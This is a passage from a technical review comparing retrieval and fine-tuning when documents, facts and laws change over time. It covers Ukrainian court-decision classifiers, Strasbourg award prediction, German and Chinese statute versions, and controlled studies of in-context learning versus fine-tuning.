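| Computer-science abstracts | 62.4 | 45.9 | 61.6 | 72.2 |

KARITA closed 43% to 60% of the gap between the old classifier and one trained on labelled later documents. The best of four other adaptation methods reached 55.2 on the clinical notes, 64.8 on the laws and 50.6 on the abstracts. Some of KARITA's gain on laws and abstracts may come from what GPT-4o-mini had already learned about newer terms, since its input included the later documents and the list of possible labels. That can't explain the 11-point gain on clinical notes, where KARITA used only a thesaurus.

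These results show that similar old documents can still be useful for training after the vocabulary has changed. KARITA changes the classifier's weights, and the classifier receives no retrieved documents when it answers, so the results aren't evidence about precedents in a prompt. The test labels were also fixed lists of 21 to 50 broad categories or common diagnosis codes, so no new classes appeared. If KARITA were given the 2025 paper on chatbots in clinics, it might well retrieve similar papers from 2023, update their wording and train the classifier on them under the old heading, "Artificial Intelligence".

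## Court decisions: classifiers trained in one era and tested in another

The main difficulty in KARITA's tests was new vocabulary. Court decisions can be harder to classify, because a reform may change both the wording of cases and the outcome of similar claims. Ukraine's courts experienced changes of this kind abruptly after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses their decisions to test fine-tuned classifiers across time.

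### Three eras of Ukrainian decisions

The dataset has about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from three eras: 2008–2013, before the war; 2014–2021, which began with the annexation of Crimea; and 2022–2026, the years of the full-scale invasion. A model reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the court approved the claim, approved part of it or dismissed it. Within each era, the earliest 80% of decisions are for training and the latest 10% for testing.

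Ovcharov fine-tuned four encoders. XLM-R Base and XLM-R Large are general multilingual models, and the two Legal-XLM-R models were pretrained on legal text. Each model was fine-tuned on one era and tested on all three. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over three runs.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLM-R Base | 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
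| | 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| | 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |
| XLM-R Large | 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| | 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| | 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Legal-XLM-R Base | 2008–2013 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 37.9 |
| | 2014–2021 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 46.0 |
| | 2022–2026 | 52.4 | 58.5 | 56.3 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | 2008–2013 | 54.2 | 45.8 | 42.0 |
| | 2014–2021 | 61.3 | 59.3 | 50.7 |
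| | 2022–2026 | 50.6 | 59.7 | 56.2 |

Ovcharov defines the forward loss as how much lower a model trained on pre-war cases scores on 2022–2026 cases than on pre-war cases. The backward loss is how much lower a model trained on 2022–2026 cases scores on pre-war cases than on cases from its own era. Both losses compare scores on two different test sets, and the 2022–2026 cases seem harder, since even the general models trained on them scored only about 60.

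To avoid this, the last two columns below compare each model with one trained on the era being tested, as Thomas and colleagues did for individual years. Both columns use the scores above, and negative numbers are gains.

| Model | Forward loss, as defined | Backward loss, as defined | Forward loss, same test set | Backward loss, same test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLM-R Base | 20.3 | −9.0 | 13.4 | −2.1 |
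| XLM-R Large | 27.2 | −9.6 | 18.1 | −0.4 |
| Legal-XLM-R Base | 11.2 | 3.8 | 18.4 | −3.3 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | 12.2 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 3.6 |

Training on pre-war cases lowers scores on the newest cases by 13 to 18 points, while training on the newest era lowers scores on pre-war cases little or not at all. The legal models' smaller forward losses are mostly an artefact of their poor scores on pre-war cases.

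### Does later legal language contain the earlier?

Ovcharov argues that the asymmetry arises because legal language accumulates. A court in 2023 still applies many old statutes alongside the wartime rules, so a model trained on its decisions learns about both, while a model trained on decisions from 2010 has no examples involving martial law.

This explanation is plausible and fits a similar asymmetry that Thomas and colleagues found with web pages. But the study doesn't test it directly, and some of its examples don't fit the data. For instance, charges of collaborating with the enemy are new, but they are criminal, and the dataset contains only civil and commercial cases. Wartime changes to procedure and deadlines are better candidates.

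The change in the mix of outcomes may also contribute. XLM-R Base, trained on pre-war cases, had an F1 score 21.8 points lower on dismissed claims from 2022–2026 than on pre-war ones, its largest drop for any outcome. Ovcharov attributes this to new grounds for dismissal. But dismissals also make up a larger share of the later data, about 22% before the war and a third in each later era, so a model trained on pre-war cases may predict dismissal too rarely.

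A simpler classifier shows much less asymmetry. A companion study, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026), reports results for classifiers that use only weighted counts of words and word pairs. On 2022–2026 cases, the pre-war classifier was 10.7 points less accurate than the one trained on that era (58.6% against 69.3%). On pre-war cases, the newest classifier was 7.0 points less accurate than the pre-war one (79.5% against 86.5%). With 1,000 test cases per era, the difference between those two losses could easily be chance.

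The labels, which software extracted from the wording of each ruling, are also in some doubt. The companion study checked 300 such labels, using a language model as a second judge. The model's judgement differed from all ten labels of "partially granted", and the check confirmed none of them. Partial approvals make up at least a third of the rulings in each era of the larger dataset, so errors in that class could matter a good deal.

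### Fine-tuning on the eras in order

Ovcharov next trained models on all three eras in sequence, either oldest first or newest first. The table gives macro-F1 after the first era and after the last. Each oldest-first score is the average of two runs, and each newest-first score comes from a single run.

| Model | Order | 2008–2013 cases, start | 2008–2013 cases, end | 2022–2026 cases, start | 2022–2026 cases, end |
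| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLM-R Base | Oldest first | 65.0 | 71.2 | 43.2 | 59.7 |
| XLM-R Large | Oldest first | 70.1 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 60.6 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | Oldest first | 49.2 | 43.6 | 40.4 | 57.2 |
| XLM-R Base | Newest first | 69.0 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 45.2 |
| XLM-R Large | Newest first | 70.4 | 73.8 | 62.1 | 49.9 |

Training in chronological order raised the general models' scores on the newest cases by 16.5 and 19.0 points, and they maintained their performance on pre-war cases. Training in reverse order lowered their scores on the newest cases, which they had trained on first, by 14.3 and 12.2 points. XLM-R Base then did no better on those cases than a model that had never trained on them.

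These results are good evidence that a fine-tuned classifier can keep up over time if someone labels recent cases and trains on them last. The older cases added little to performance on the newest era. XLM-R models trained on 2022–2026 alone scored 60.3 and 59.1 there, about the same as models trained on all three eras in sequence. The full sequence improved scores on pre-war cases by two or three points.

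*ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) compared chronological training with shuffling all the eras together, which Ovcharov didn't do. Its six tasks involved British laws, EU laws and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Training in time order improved performance on later documents in three tasks, so it is a sensible default, but in others the models fitted recent data too closely. Methods that limit forgetting, such as mixing in some older examples, reduced this problem.

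### Frozen models on the same three eras

The companion study tested two language models that had never trained on old cases, NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and gave them only instructions. They classified 504 decisions, 168 from each of three eras, with equal numbers of the three outcomes.

| Model | 2008–2013 | 2014–2021 | 2022–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron Super 3, accuracy | 90.5% | 82.7% | 61.3% |
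| Qwen3 235B, accuracy | 88.1% | 86.3% | 66.1% |

The declines of 29.2 and 22.0 points are as large as the forward losses of the general encoders. These models were not fine-tuned, so fine-tuning on an old era can't explain the declines. The newest cases may be harder or have noisier labels, or the models may have seen less recent legal text in pretraining.

In a separate test on 273 decisions, the companion study also put three solved cases into the prompt. These were fixed examples, not similar cases found by a search. Accuracy fell for four of the seven models, by as much as 26 points for Qwen3 235B. Ovcharov suspects that the many word forms of Ukrainian make examples confusing, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller Qwen3 32B improved by 2.9 points.

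Neither Ukrainian study tested retrieval. The era study shows how much performance a fine-tuned classifier can lose after an abrupt change and how much of that loss new labels can recover. It doesn't show whether a model using precedents retrieved from the same old decisions would have lost less.

### Retrieval against fine-tuning in law

Retrieval has a clear advantage over fine-tuning when labelled cases are scarce. *Retrieval-Based Multi-Label Legal Annotation* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2026) labelled Strasbourg cases by finding their nearest neighbours with a frozen embedding model. With 100 training cases, this method achieved a micro-F1 of 48.29, compared with 27.87 for a fine-tuned legal encoder.

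The comparison varies the amount of data, not the kind of shift. According to Santosh and colleagues, the usual version of this Strasbourg dataset has training cases from 2001–2016 and test cases from 2017–2019. If Zhang and colleagues used that version, they tested on later cases than they trained on. Even so, a 20-point lead with 100 examples doesn't show which method's gain lasts longer, because there is no matching result on a clean split.

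*How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful comparison. The task is to predict how much money the Strasbourg court awarded for harm such as distress. Training cases run to July 2019, and test cases run from December 2021 to March 2026. Pu and colleagues split the test cases into 1,000 that resemble the training data in features such as country and number of applicants, and 1,897 that are less familiar.

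The retrieval method finds the 20 most similar training cases and predicts their median award, without a language model. On familiar cases, its average error was €8,796, against €8,404 for the best fine-tuned encoder. On less familiar cases, the errors were nearly equal, at €10,980 for retrieval and €10,955 for the encoder. This is weak evidence that retrieval generalises better, because a second version of the search did slightly worse on the less familiar cases, at €11,138. Both methods were only modestly better than predicting €3,200 for every case, which gave average errors of €9,752 on familiar cases and €11,668 on less familiar ones.

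Pu and colleagues then gave four language models up to five retrieved cases, including the awards and the court's reasons for each award. The table compares the models' average errors, in euros, with their errors when the prompt guided their reasoning but contained no cases.

| Model | Familiar, no precedents | Familiar, with precedents | Less familiar, no precedents | Less familiar, with precedents |
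| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9,777 | 11,127 | 11,312 | 16,836 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 13,220 | 13,518 | 22,170 | 29,741 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13,468 | 10,007 | 18,478 | 12,553 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10,754 | 13,342 | 19,172 | 26,642 |

Retrieved precedents made three of the four models less accurate, especially on less familiar cases, where the decline was much larger. GPT-OSS-20B improved on both groups but still did worse than always guessing €3,200. Each average comes from a single run and is sensitive to a few enormous errors. In one case with 195 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million when the court had awarded €7,500.

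### The facts of a past case and its recorded outcome

A precedent contains both facts and an outcome, and the two can affect a model differently. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, separated them in an experiment on 65 refund, warranty and claim requests that were close calls under written policies. In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rental runs out after ten minutes.

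Each prompt contained the policy, the request and three past cases that differed from the request in only a few details. When Yao and colleagues switched the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" without changing the facts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39.1 percentage points. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points.

The facts of the cases shown alongside a request had the opposite effect. With no outcomes shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 23.8 percentage points lower beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. All six Claude and GPT models in the study showed the same pattern. Contrast may explain it, since having only ten minutes of hot water can look like a minor inconvenience next to a rental with no water at all.

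The models differed more in how they treated recorded outcomes. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna followed them, but Yao and colleagues found no reliable tendency to do so in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Yao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek with a keyword search over a store of cases. Reversing every stored outcome moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.9 points towards the reversed outcomes, or by 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request.

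The effects may differ in size for court cases, especially where the prompt contains no written rule to apply. A model that copies the outcomes of old cases can become much less accurate when a court changes its practice. Suppose a court used to dismiss 80% of late claims and, after a reform, dismisses 30%. A model that copies the majority outcome of five similar old cases would have been right about 77% of the time before the reform, but about 32% of the time after it. A classifier fine-tuned on the same old cases would probably make the same mistake.

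Adding new decisions to the store may not help much at first. If it holds 1,000 old late claims and 100 new ones, all equally similar to the case at hand, most of the five precedents will still be old and accuracy rises only to about 34%. A model that pays little attention to recorded outcomes would suffer less from the old cases, but it would also learn less from the new ones. (If the reform is a written amendment, the system can instead retrieve the new statute, an approach that *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes as standard.)

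One remedy is to favour recent precedents. *PILOT* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for Strasbourg cases by dividing each past case's similarity score by a number that grows with the case's age. A fine-tuned classifier then receives the text of the new case and the outcomes of the best matches. On later cases, its F1 was 71.2 with these precedents and 70.1 without them. The gain is small, given that scores varied by about 0.8 points between runs, and some of it may come from fresher evidence, because earlier test cases were added to the store during testing. A plain fine-tuned encoder scored 79.6 on a random split of the same data and 67.7 on later cases, so retrieving recent precedents recovered only a small part of that 11.9-point drop.

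## Changing facts and laws: retrieved documents against updated weights

Retrieval can help much more than it did with the Strasbourg cases if a document contains the new answer. Before January 2025, for example, a German tenant had to object to a notice of termination in a signed letter. Since then, an email has been enough. A model with the new section of the Civil Code in its prompt only has to apply it, whereas five similar cases from 2023 would all suggest that an email is invalid.

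When a fact changes, training has to add the new fact to the weights without damaging what the model already knew. That includes the old fact, which is still the right answer to questions about the past.

### Facts that changed in 2024 and 2025

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared the two approaches on facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025. They chose subjects in ten fields, such as politics, sport and company leadership, and used a language model to extract 513 dated facts about them from Wikipedia. One subject is the title of world's richest person, which changed hands six times in that period. The questions are of five kinds:

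- Historical (111 questions): facts from before 2024, such as who was the richest person in March 2014.
- Single fact (513): who held the title on 20 August 2025.
- Several dates (218): everyone who held the title during 2024.
- Several subjects (59): which company's rising share price cost Elon Musk the title on 10 September 2025.
- Commonsense (817): multiple-choice questions from an existing test, TruthfulQA.

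Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, whose training data all ended before 2024. They updated weights only in Llama, using LoRA and three knowledge-editing methods. ROME and MEMIT alter the particular weights that seem to store a fact, while WISE keeps its edits in a separate memory. Ordinary RAG put the four most similar facts into the prompt, and ReAct RAG let the model search up to three times. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers for Llama.

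| Method | Historical | Single fact | Several dates | Several subjects | Commonsense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 46.5 |
| LoRA | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary RAG | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
| ReAct RAG | 6.3 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 | 48.0 |
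| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.6 |

LoRA was easily the best of the weight updates. It taught Llama most of the single facts, but the model could rarely combine them. Llama also answered 12 fewer of the 111 historical questions correctly after the update, and 43 fewer of the 817 commonsense ones. The editing methods did no better than leaving the model alone. They are designed to replace an old fact with a new one, which doesn't suit a title whose holder keeps changing. After WISE's edits, Llama named Musk as the richest person on all five dates in one set of questions, which was correct for two of them.

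Ordinary RAG did well on questions that needed a single fact and much worse on those that needed several. Four retrieved facts will often be too few, because each subject has roughly three to seven.

RAG also did far worse than LoRA on historical questions, which is surprising because RAG leaves the weights untouched. The likely cause is the prompt, which restricted the model to the retrieved facts when the store contained nothing from before 2024. The model was therefore not supposed to answer who was richest in 2014, even if its weights held the answer. GPT-4o fell from 61.3% to 9.9% in the same way. This looks more like a fault in the instruction than a limit of retrieval, and a sentence allowing the model to use its own knowledge might have fixed most of it.

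### What a timeline added

Chronos, which Liu and colleagues propose as a stronger baseline, is also a retrieval method. It works in five steps:

1. The model extracts the question's subjects and the period it asks about.
2. A search scores each stored fact as 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × e^(−d/180), where d is the number of days between the fact's date and that period.
3. The model writes down relevant facts that it remembers, with dates, and the system places these and the retrieved facts on one timeline.
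4. The model adds further facts or requests another search, and the system links the facts about each subject in order of date. The result is what Liu and colleagues call an Event Evolution Graph.
5. The model answers from two views of the graph, one showing all events in the period and the other showing each subject's history.

The search formula can't settle most questions by itself. For the question about 20 August 2025, the right answer is Musk, but he had regained the title 438 days earlier, on 8 June 2024, so the date of that fact adds only 0.02 to its score. Larry Ellison took the title 21 days *after* the date in question, and the date of that fact adds 0.22. The fact about Musk should still be among the four retrieved, because only two facts about the title are closer in date. Given the retrieved facts in date order, the model can infer that Musk's spell lasted until September 2025.

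Tests that removed parts of Chronos support this explanation. With GPT-4o, leaving out the subject histories lowered scores by 17 points on questions about several dates and by 20 on those about several subjects. Using ordinary similarity search instead lowered them by 9 and 12 points. Without the step in which the model writes down what it remembers, the historical score fell from 64.0% to 6.3%, which fits the suspicion about the RAG prompt.

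Chronos also used several model calls per question, and its final prompt invited the model to reason step by step, while the ordinary RAG prompt allowed only the answer. Some of its lead may come from this extra reasoning. There were also only 59 questions about several subjects, so a ten-point gap on them amounts to about six questions.

### How much training a new fact takes

Weight updates can do better than these results suggest. *PASTA* (2026) reports using a combination of paraphrasing and self-training to raise a model's accuracy on questions about new facts from 0.02 to 0.82.

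The two methods differ in how much training an update needs, though. *KARLA* (2026) tested updating by replacing all the facts about an entity with those of another entity of the same type. The retrieval-based model needed only the new knowledge base. Ordinary models fine-tuned with LoRA needed hundreds of training steps to learn the same changes, although larger ones needed fewer. This difference would matter to a newsroom that updates a few facts an hour, but might not matter to a company that retrains every quarter.

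### German statutes and the date of the facts

Laws suit retrieval because official texts record each rule and the date it took effect. But lawyers often need an old version, so it is unsafe to always retrieve the latest one.

*Asking For An Old Friend* tests for two kinds of failure with 312 questions about German statutes. The first is applying a repealed rule because the model's training ended before the change, as with the tenant's email. The second is applying a new rule to old facts. In one question, police order a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge who was available. The order was unlawful at the time, but an amendment in August 2017 made such orders lawful.

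Legal experts accepted 312 of the 697 questions that a language model wrote from pairs of statute versions. Of the accepted questions, 115 depend on a rule that changed after the tested models' training, 113 on an older version of one provision, and 84 on several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. Two models answered the first group, and three newer models answered the rest.

Each model answered the questions in four settings, with no documents, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval from a database of dated statutes. Both first extract the date of the facts from the question and discard every version of a statute that was not in force on that date. One then finds the most similar passages, while the other lets the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents. The table shows the percentage of answers whose outcome another language model judged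 fully correct.

| Question type | Model | No documents | Web search | Dated statutes, similarity | Dated statutes, contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New rule | GPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| New rule | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| Old rule | GPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Old rule | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| Old rule | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 44.2 |
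| Several provisions | GPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |

Retrieval from dated statutes beat web search in every row. Compared with giving no documents, web search helped the Claude models a lot but made GPT-5.2 slightly worse. The scores without documents are hard to interpret. Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, so models can get some right by guessing, and GPT-5.1 never gave fully correct reasoning for the new rules. The prompt also told models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient, even when it provided none. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions about one older provision.

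It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from filtering by date. The paper reports that accuracy dropped substantially on a subset of questions without the filter, but gives no figures. The evidence that models prefer new rules is mixed. Models scored significantly lower on older facts only when they used web search. The difference was 0.20 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because search engines favour current versions of statutes.

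### Which date counts

The German questions are simpler because the date in each one determines which version of the law to fetch. Real disputes can span a legal reform. For example, a Chinese court might decide a case in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016, but China's Civil Code replaced the earlier statutes in 2021. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, built a test from 51,956 civil judgments from this period. Models had to read the facts and claims and name the right version of each provision that applied.

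All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old. Most of their errors came from citing the Civil Code where an earlier statute applied. This is much stronger evidence of a bias towards new law than the German study found. The models had also learned about the old law. When shown a provision and asked which statute it came from, they were right at least 88% of the time.

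A short reminder to consider when events happened and whether a law applies retroactively helped many of the models. At medium reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 13% to 50% on old-law cases, with no new documents or training. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 3% to 10%. Huang and colleagues argue that filtering by date can't solve the problem alone, because someone first has to decide which event matters and whether an exception makes the new law apply to it.

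Training can help a model search for the right version of a law. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that search agents rarely put a date in their legal queries, so they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to include one and gave it a date-filtered statute search. Training the model to search while keeping the law in a database seems sensible for anything that changes often.

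### When the right page is in the prompt

A model can retrieve a document that contains the answer and still answer incorrectly. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%. For the best models, most of the remaining failures occurred even though the search had found the necessary evidence, usually because of misleading information on other pages.

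In a controlled version, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly when given only the right pages. Accuracy fell to 64.6% when outdated pages were added, and to 55.6% when the added pages were a mixture of outdated ones and ones on a slightly different question. For example, if the question is who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often, counting engineers, a newer page might name Taylor Swift, who holds the record among artists. A model that relies only on the latest page would then answer incorrectly.

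The models relied heavily on dates when dates were available. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, without changing their text, lowered performance by 7.3 points. A system that retrieves old and new versions together should therefore at least keep the date attached to each version.

### Tasks that seemed to need new weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues for training. It compares eight ways to update one small model, Qwen3-8B, as new data arrives in stages. None of them retrieves past cases. Two change only the prompt, with GEPA rewriting the instructions by trial and error and ACE keeping a growing set of notes. Four change the weights, including ordinary fine-tuning; self-distillation, which keeps the model close to its previous version; and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The other two compress information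 into small added components or temporary weight changes.

The clearest result in favour of updating weights comes from three unrelated tasks learned in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three tasks. But GEPA lost this gain because it carried a single prompt from one task to the next. Someone who knows which task a question belongs to could save a prompt for each task and use the right one, and a retrieval store would keep the old examples.

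The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA got the best scores on changed facts but did worse on facts that had stayed the same. Self-distillation's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, but this drop disappeared in a cleaned-up version of the test, which removed trivial edits and gave credit for partly correct answers. In that version, ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation neither taught the model the changed facts nor harmed its performance on the stable ones, while GRPO's score rose from a baseline of 0.17 to about 0.22 in the last stage.

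The model had little chance to learn these facts from any of the weight updates. Each stage used 500 examples and about 16 training steps, whereas LoRA needed hundreds of steps in *KARLA*. The paper also counts the 50 changed facts used for testing separately from the 500 used for training. If the two sets don't overlap, the answers were never in the training data. The comparison omits the obvious alternative for this task, a search over the new Wikipedia pages.

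The third task is closer to working with precedents, because no document states the answer. The model reads a company's annual filing and predicts whether its share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. Training went year by year from 2015 to 2020. Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on them. GEPA had filled its prompt with general advice about reading financial reports, which didn't help.

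The paper treats this as a task where a model must accumulate weak signals through training, but the evidence is thin. The test had 50 filings per year, and the final score on later years can only come from 2020, so its standard error is about 7 points. Cartridges, a compression method that learns a compact substitute for a long prompt, held steady at 55–58% with the original weights frozen. So even if the signal is real, the result doesn't show that the model's own weights had to change.

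Notes in the prompt helped with the fourth task, a series of linked actions in web apps, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it. ACE's notes raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step sequences from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from zero to 40.0%. So the prompt could hold practical lessons about how to use an app, but a single evolving prompt did badly when it had to cover several subjects or capture a weak statistical pattern.

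### What carries over to precedents

Retrieval helps most here when the retrieved text contains the answer. Adding retrieved facts raised Llama's score on single-fact questions from 11% to 80%. In the chemistry study, adding eight years of reactions to the corpus raised the score on the 2025 set by only about eight points, because the model still had to choose and adapt a suitable example. A new precedent helps only with cases that resemble it, whereas a correct sentence about who runs a company can answer every question on that point.

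Documents also tend to overlap more than precedents do. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) checked 203 programming questions about LangChain, a software toolkit, against documentation from 2024 and 2025. The main LangChain collection shrank by two thirds in that year, but the later documents still supported the answers to all but one question, largely because related projects covered the same material. A precedent such as a rare reaction or an unusual court case may have no such substitute.

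Adding a solved case to a store is as quick as adding a document, so retrieved precedents are also easy to update. Training on new cases likewise risks damaging old abilities, although the general models trained on the Ukrainian eras in order avoided this.

Filtering by date is harder to apply to precedents than to statutes. A statute version has a start date and an end date, but a precedent has only the date of the decision, and usually nobody marks it as obsolete when the rule behind it changes. In law, the statutes that a decision cites could indicate that it may be obsolete. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cite law since amended or repealed. For the Supreme Court, the share was 67%. A search for precedents could flag these decisions or rank them lower.

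But removing all the flagged precedents would probably go too far. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave 13 models the current text of a statute instead of the text in force at the time of the case. Scores fell by 0.45 on a ten-point scale where the rule itself had changed, but did not fall where only the wording had changed. Many of the flagged precedents would therefore still lead to the right answer.

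## A controlled test of the same information in context and in training

Field studies rarely give retrieval and fine-tuning exactly the same evidence, and retrieval can fail just because the search misses the right item. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, avoided both problems by inventing sets of facts that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. They gave these facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash either as training data or in the prompt.

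The prompt normally contained the entire dataset, so the model didn't depend on a search that could fail. For the largest datasets, the team used a random eighth of the documents, which repeated many of the same facts, because long prompts made the model less accurate. The results therefore show roughly what a model can do with information that is sure to be in its prompt, and real retrieval will often do worse.

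### The invented facts and the questions

The table shows one item of each main type. A model has to draw a conclusion that the text implies but does not state.

| Test | Training text or prompt | Correct conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrity reversal | Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | The director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington |
| Nonsense reversal | Femp are more dangerous than glon | Glon are less dangerous than femp |
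| Syllogism | All glon are yomp. All troff are glon. | All troff are yomp |
| Reversal in a class hierarchy | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds |
| Syllogism in a class hierarchy | Gruds are abmes. Abmes are rony. | Gruds are rony |

The class hierarchy copies real relations among 110 categories of animals and objects but replaces the words with nonsense. Dogs become "gruds", mammals become "abmes", and "warm-blooded" becomes "rony". A set of 2,200 short articles describes the categories in varied styles. In a further test, the model receives only a category's parent class and must infer everything that follows from it.

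The team scored each answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the correct conclusion and to several wrong ones. The prompt did not list these options.

The difference was largest for the celebrities. The model was almost always right with the dataset in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names would give 25%, about what the model scored without the facts. Fine-tuning did worse than guessing because the training text also described a second group of celebrities, sometimes putting the description before the name. The fine-tuned model learned to complete any description with a name from that second group, so its near-zero score reflects this learned pattern as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

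The prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on nonsense reversals. Nonsense words seem to make long prompts harder to use, since accuracy also fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. The prompt was much better than fine-tuning on the separate syllogisms and moderately better on the class hierarchy overall, but it barely helped with the withheld categories, which remained difficult for both methods.

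### Where fine-tuning generalised

Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in the class hierarchy, where other facts can point to the same conclusion. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, as birds do, so it can connect eagles with birds by association. Fine-tuning also got some of the separate syllogisms right, perhaps because their correct conclusions link words that the training text already connects. This shortcut fails for many syllogisms that contain "some" instead of "all".

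*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, supports the explanation by association. The team trained small models from scratch on two versions of a larger hierarchy. When similar entities shared many properties, ordinary training generalised fairly well, even to reversals. When the team chose questions and wrong answers that made these shared properties less useful as clues, accuracy fell and retrieved documents gave a clearer advantage.

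Model size mattered too. On the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat the prompt on some parts of the hierarchy test, including syllogisms.

One of the experiments with Gemini used solved examples instead of statements of fact, which makes it more relevant to precedents. The model had to learn an invented procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, which turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and "sin" into "meep". With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. As the number of examples grew, fine-tuning improved while the results from prompting hardly changed. Both methods worked about as well on new combinations of familiar rules as on combinations that had appeared in the examples.

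Fine-tuning can carry over to subjects missing from the fine-tuning data if the model already knows the relevant facts. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) pretrained a two-layer model on eight attributes of 256 invented subjects. The model scored almost zero on prompts equivalent to "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where it had to work out that the next word should be a country. After fine-tuning on such lists for half the subjects, it could also complete them for the other half.

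The fine-tuning had taught no new facts about the other half. According to Vasudeva and colleagues, it taught the model how to infer the requested attribute from a prompt, a skill that is the same for every subject. Fine-tuning may likewise handle a class-shifted split if the model knows the new subjects from pretraining and lacks only the procedure.

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

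If a model can draw a conclusion from a prompt but not from its weights, one remedy is to add the conclusion to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse single sentences, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yielded "zax are shorter than trillips". They also put the whole dataset in a prompt and asked for everything that could be inferred by combining one document with the rest.

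Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences did about as well on the celebrity reversals as putting the dataset in the prompt. It did better on the nonsense reversals, the separate syllogisms and many of the hierarchy tests. The extra computation happens once, before training, and the model can then answer without the facts in its prompt.

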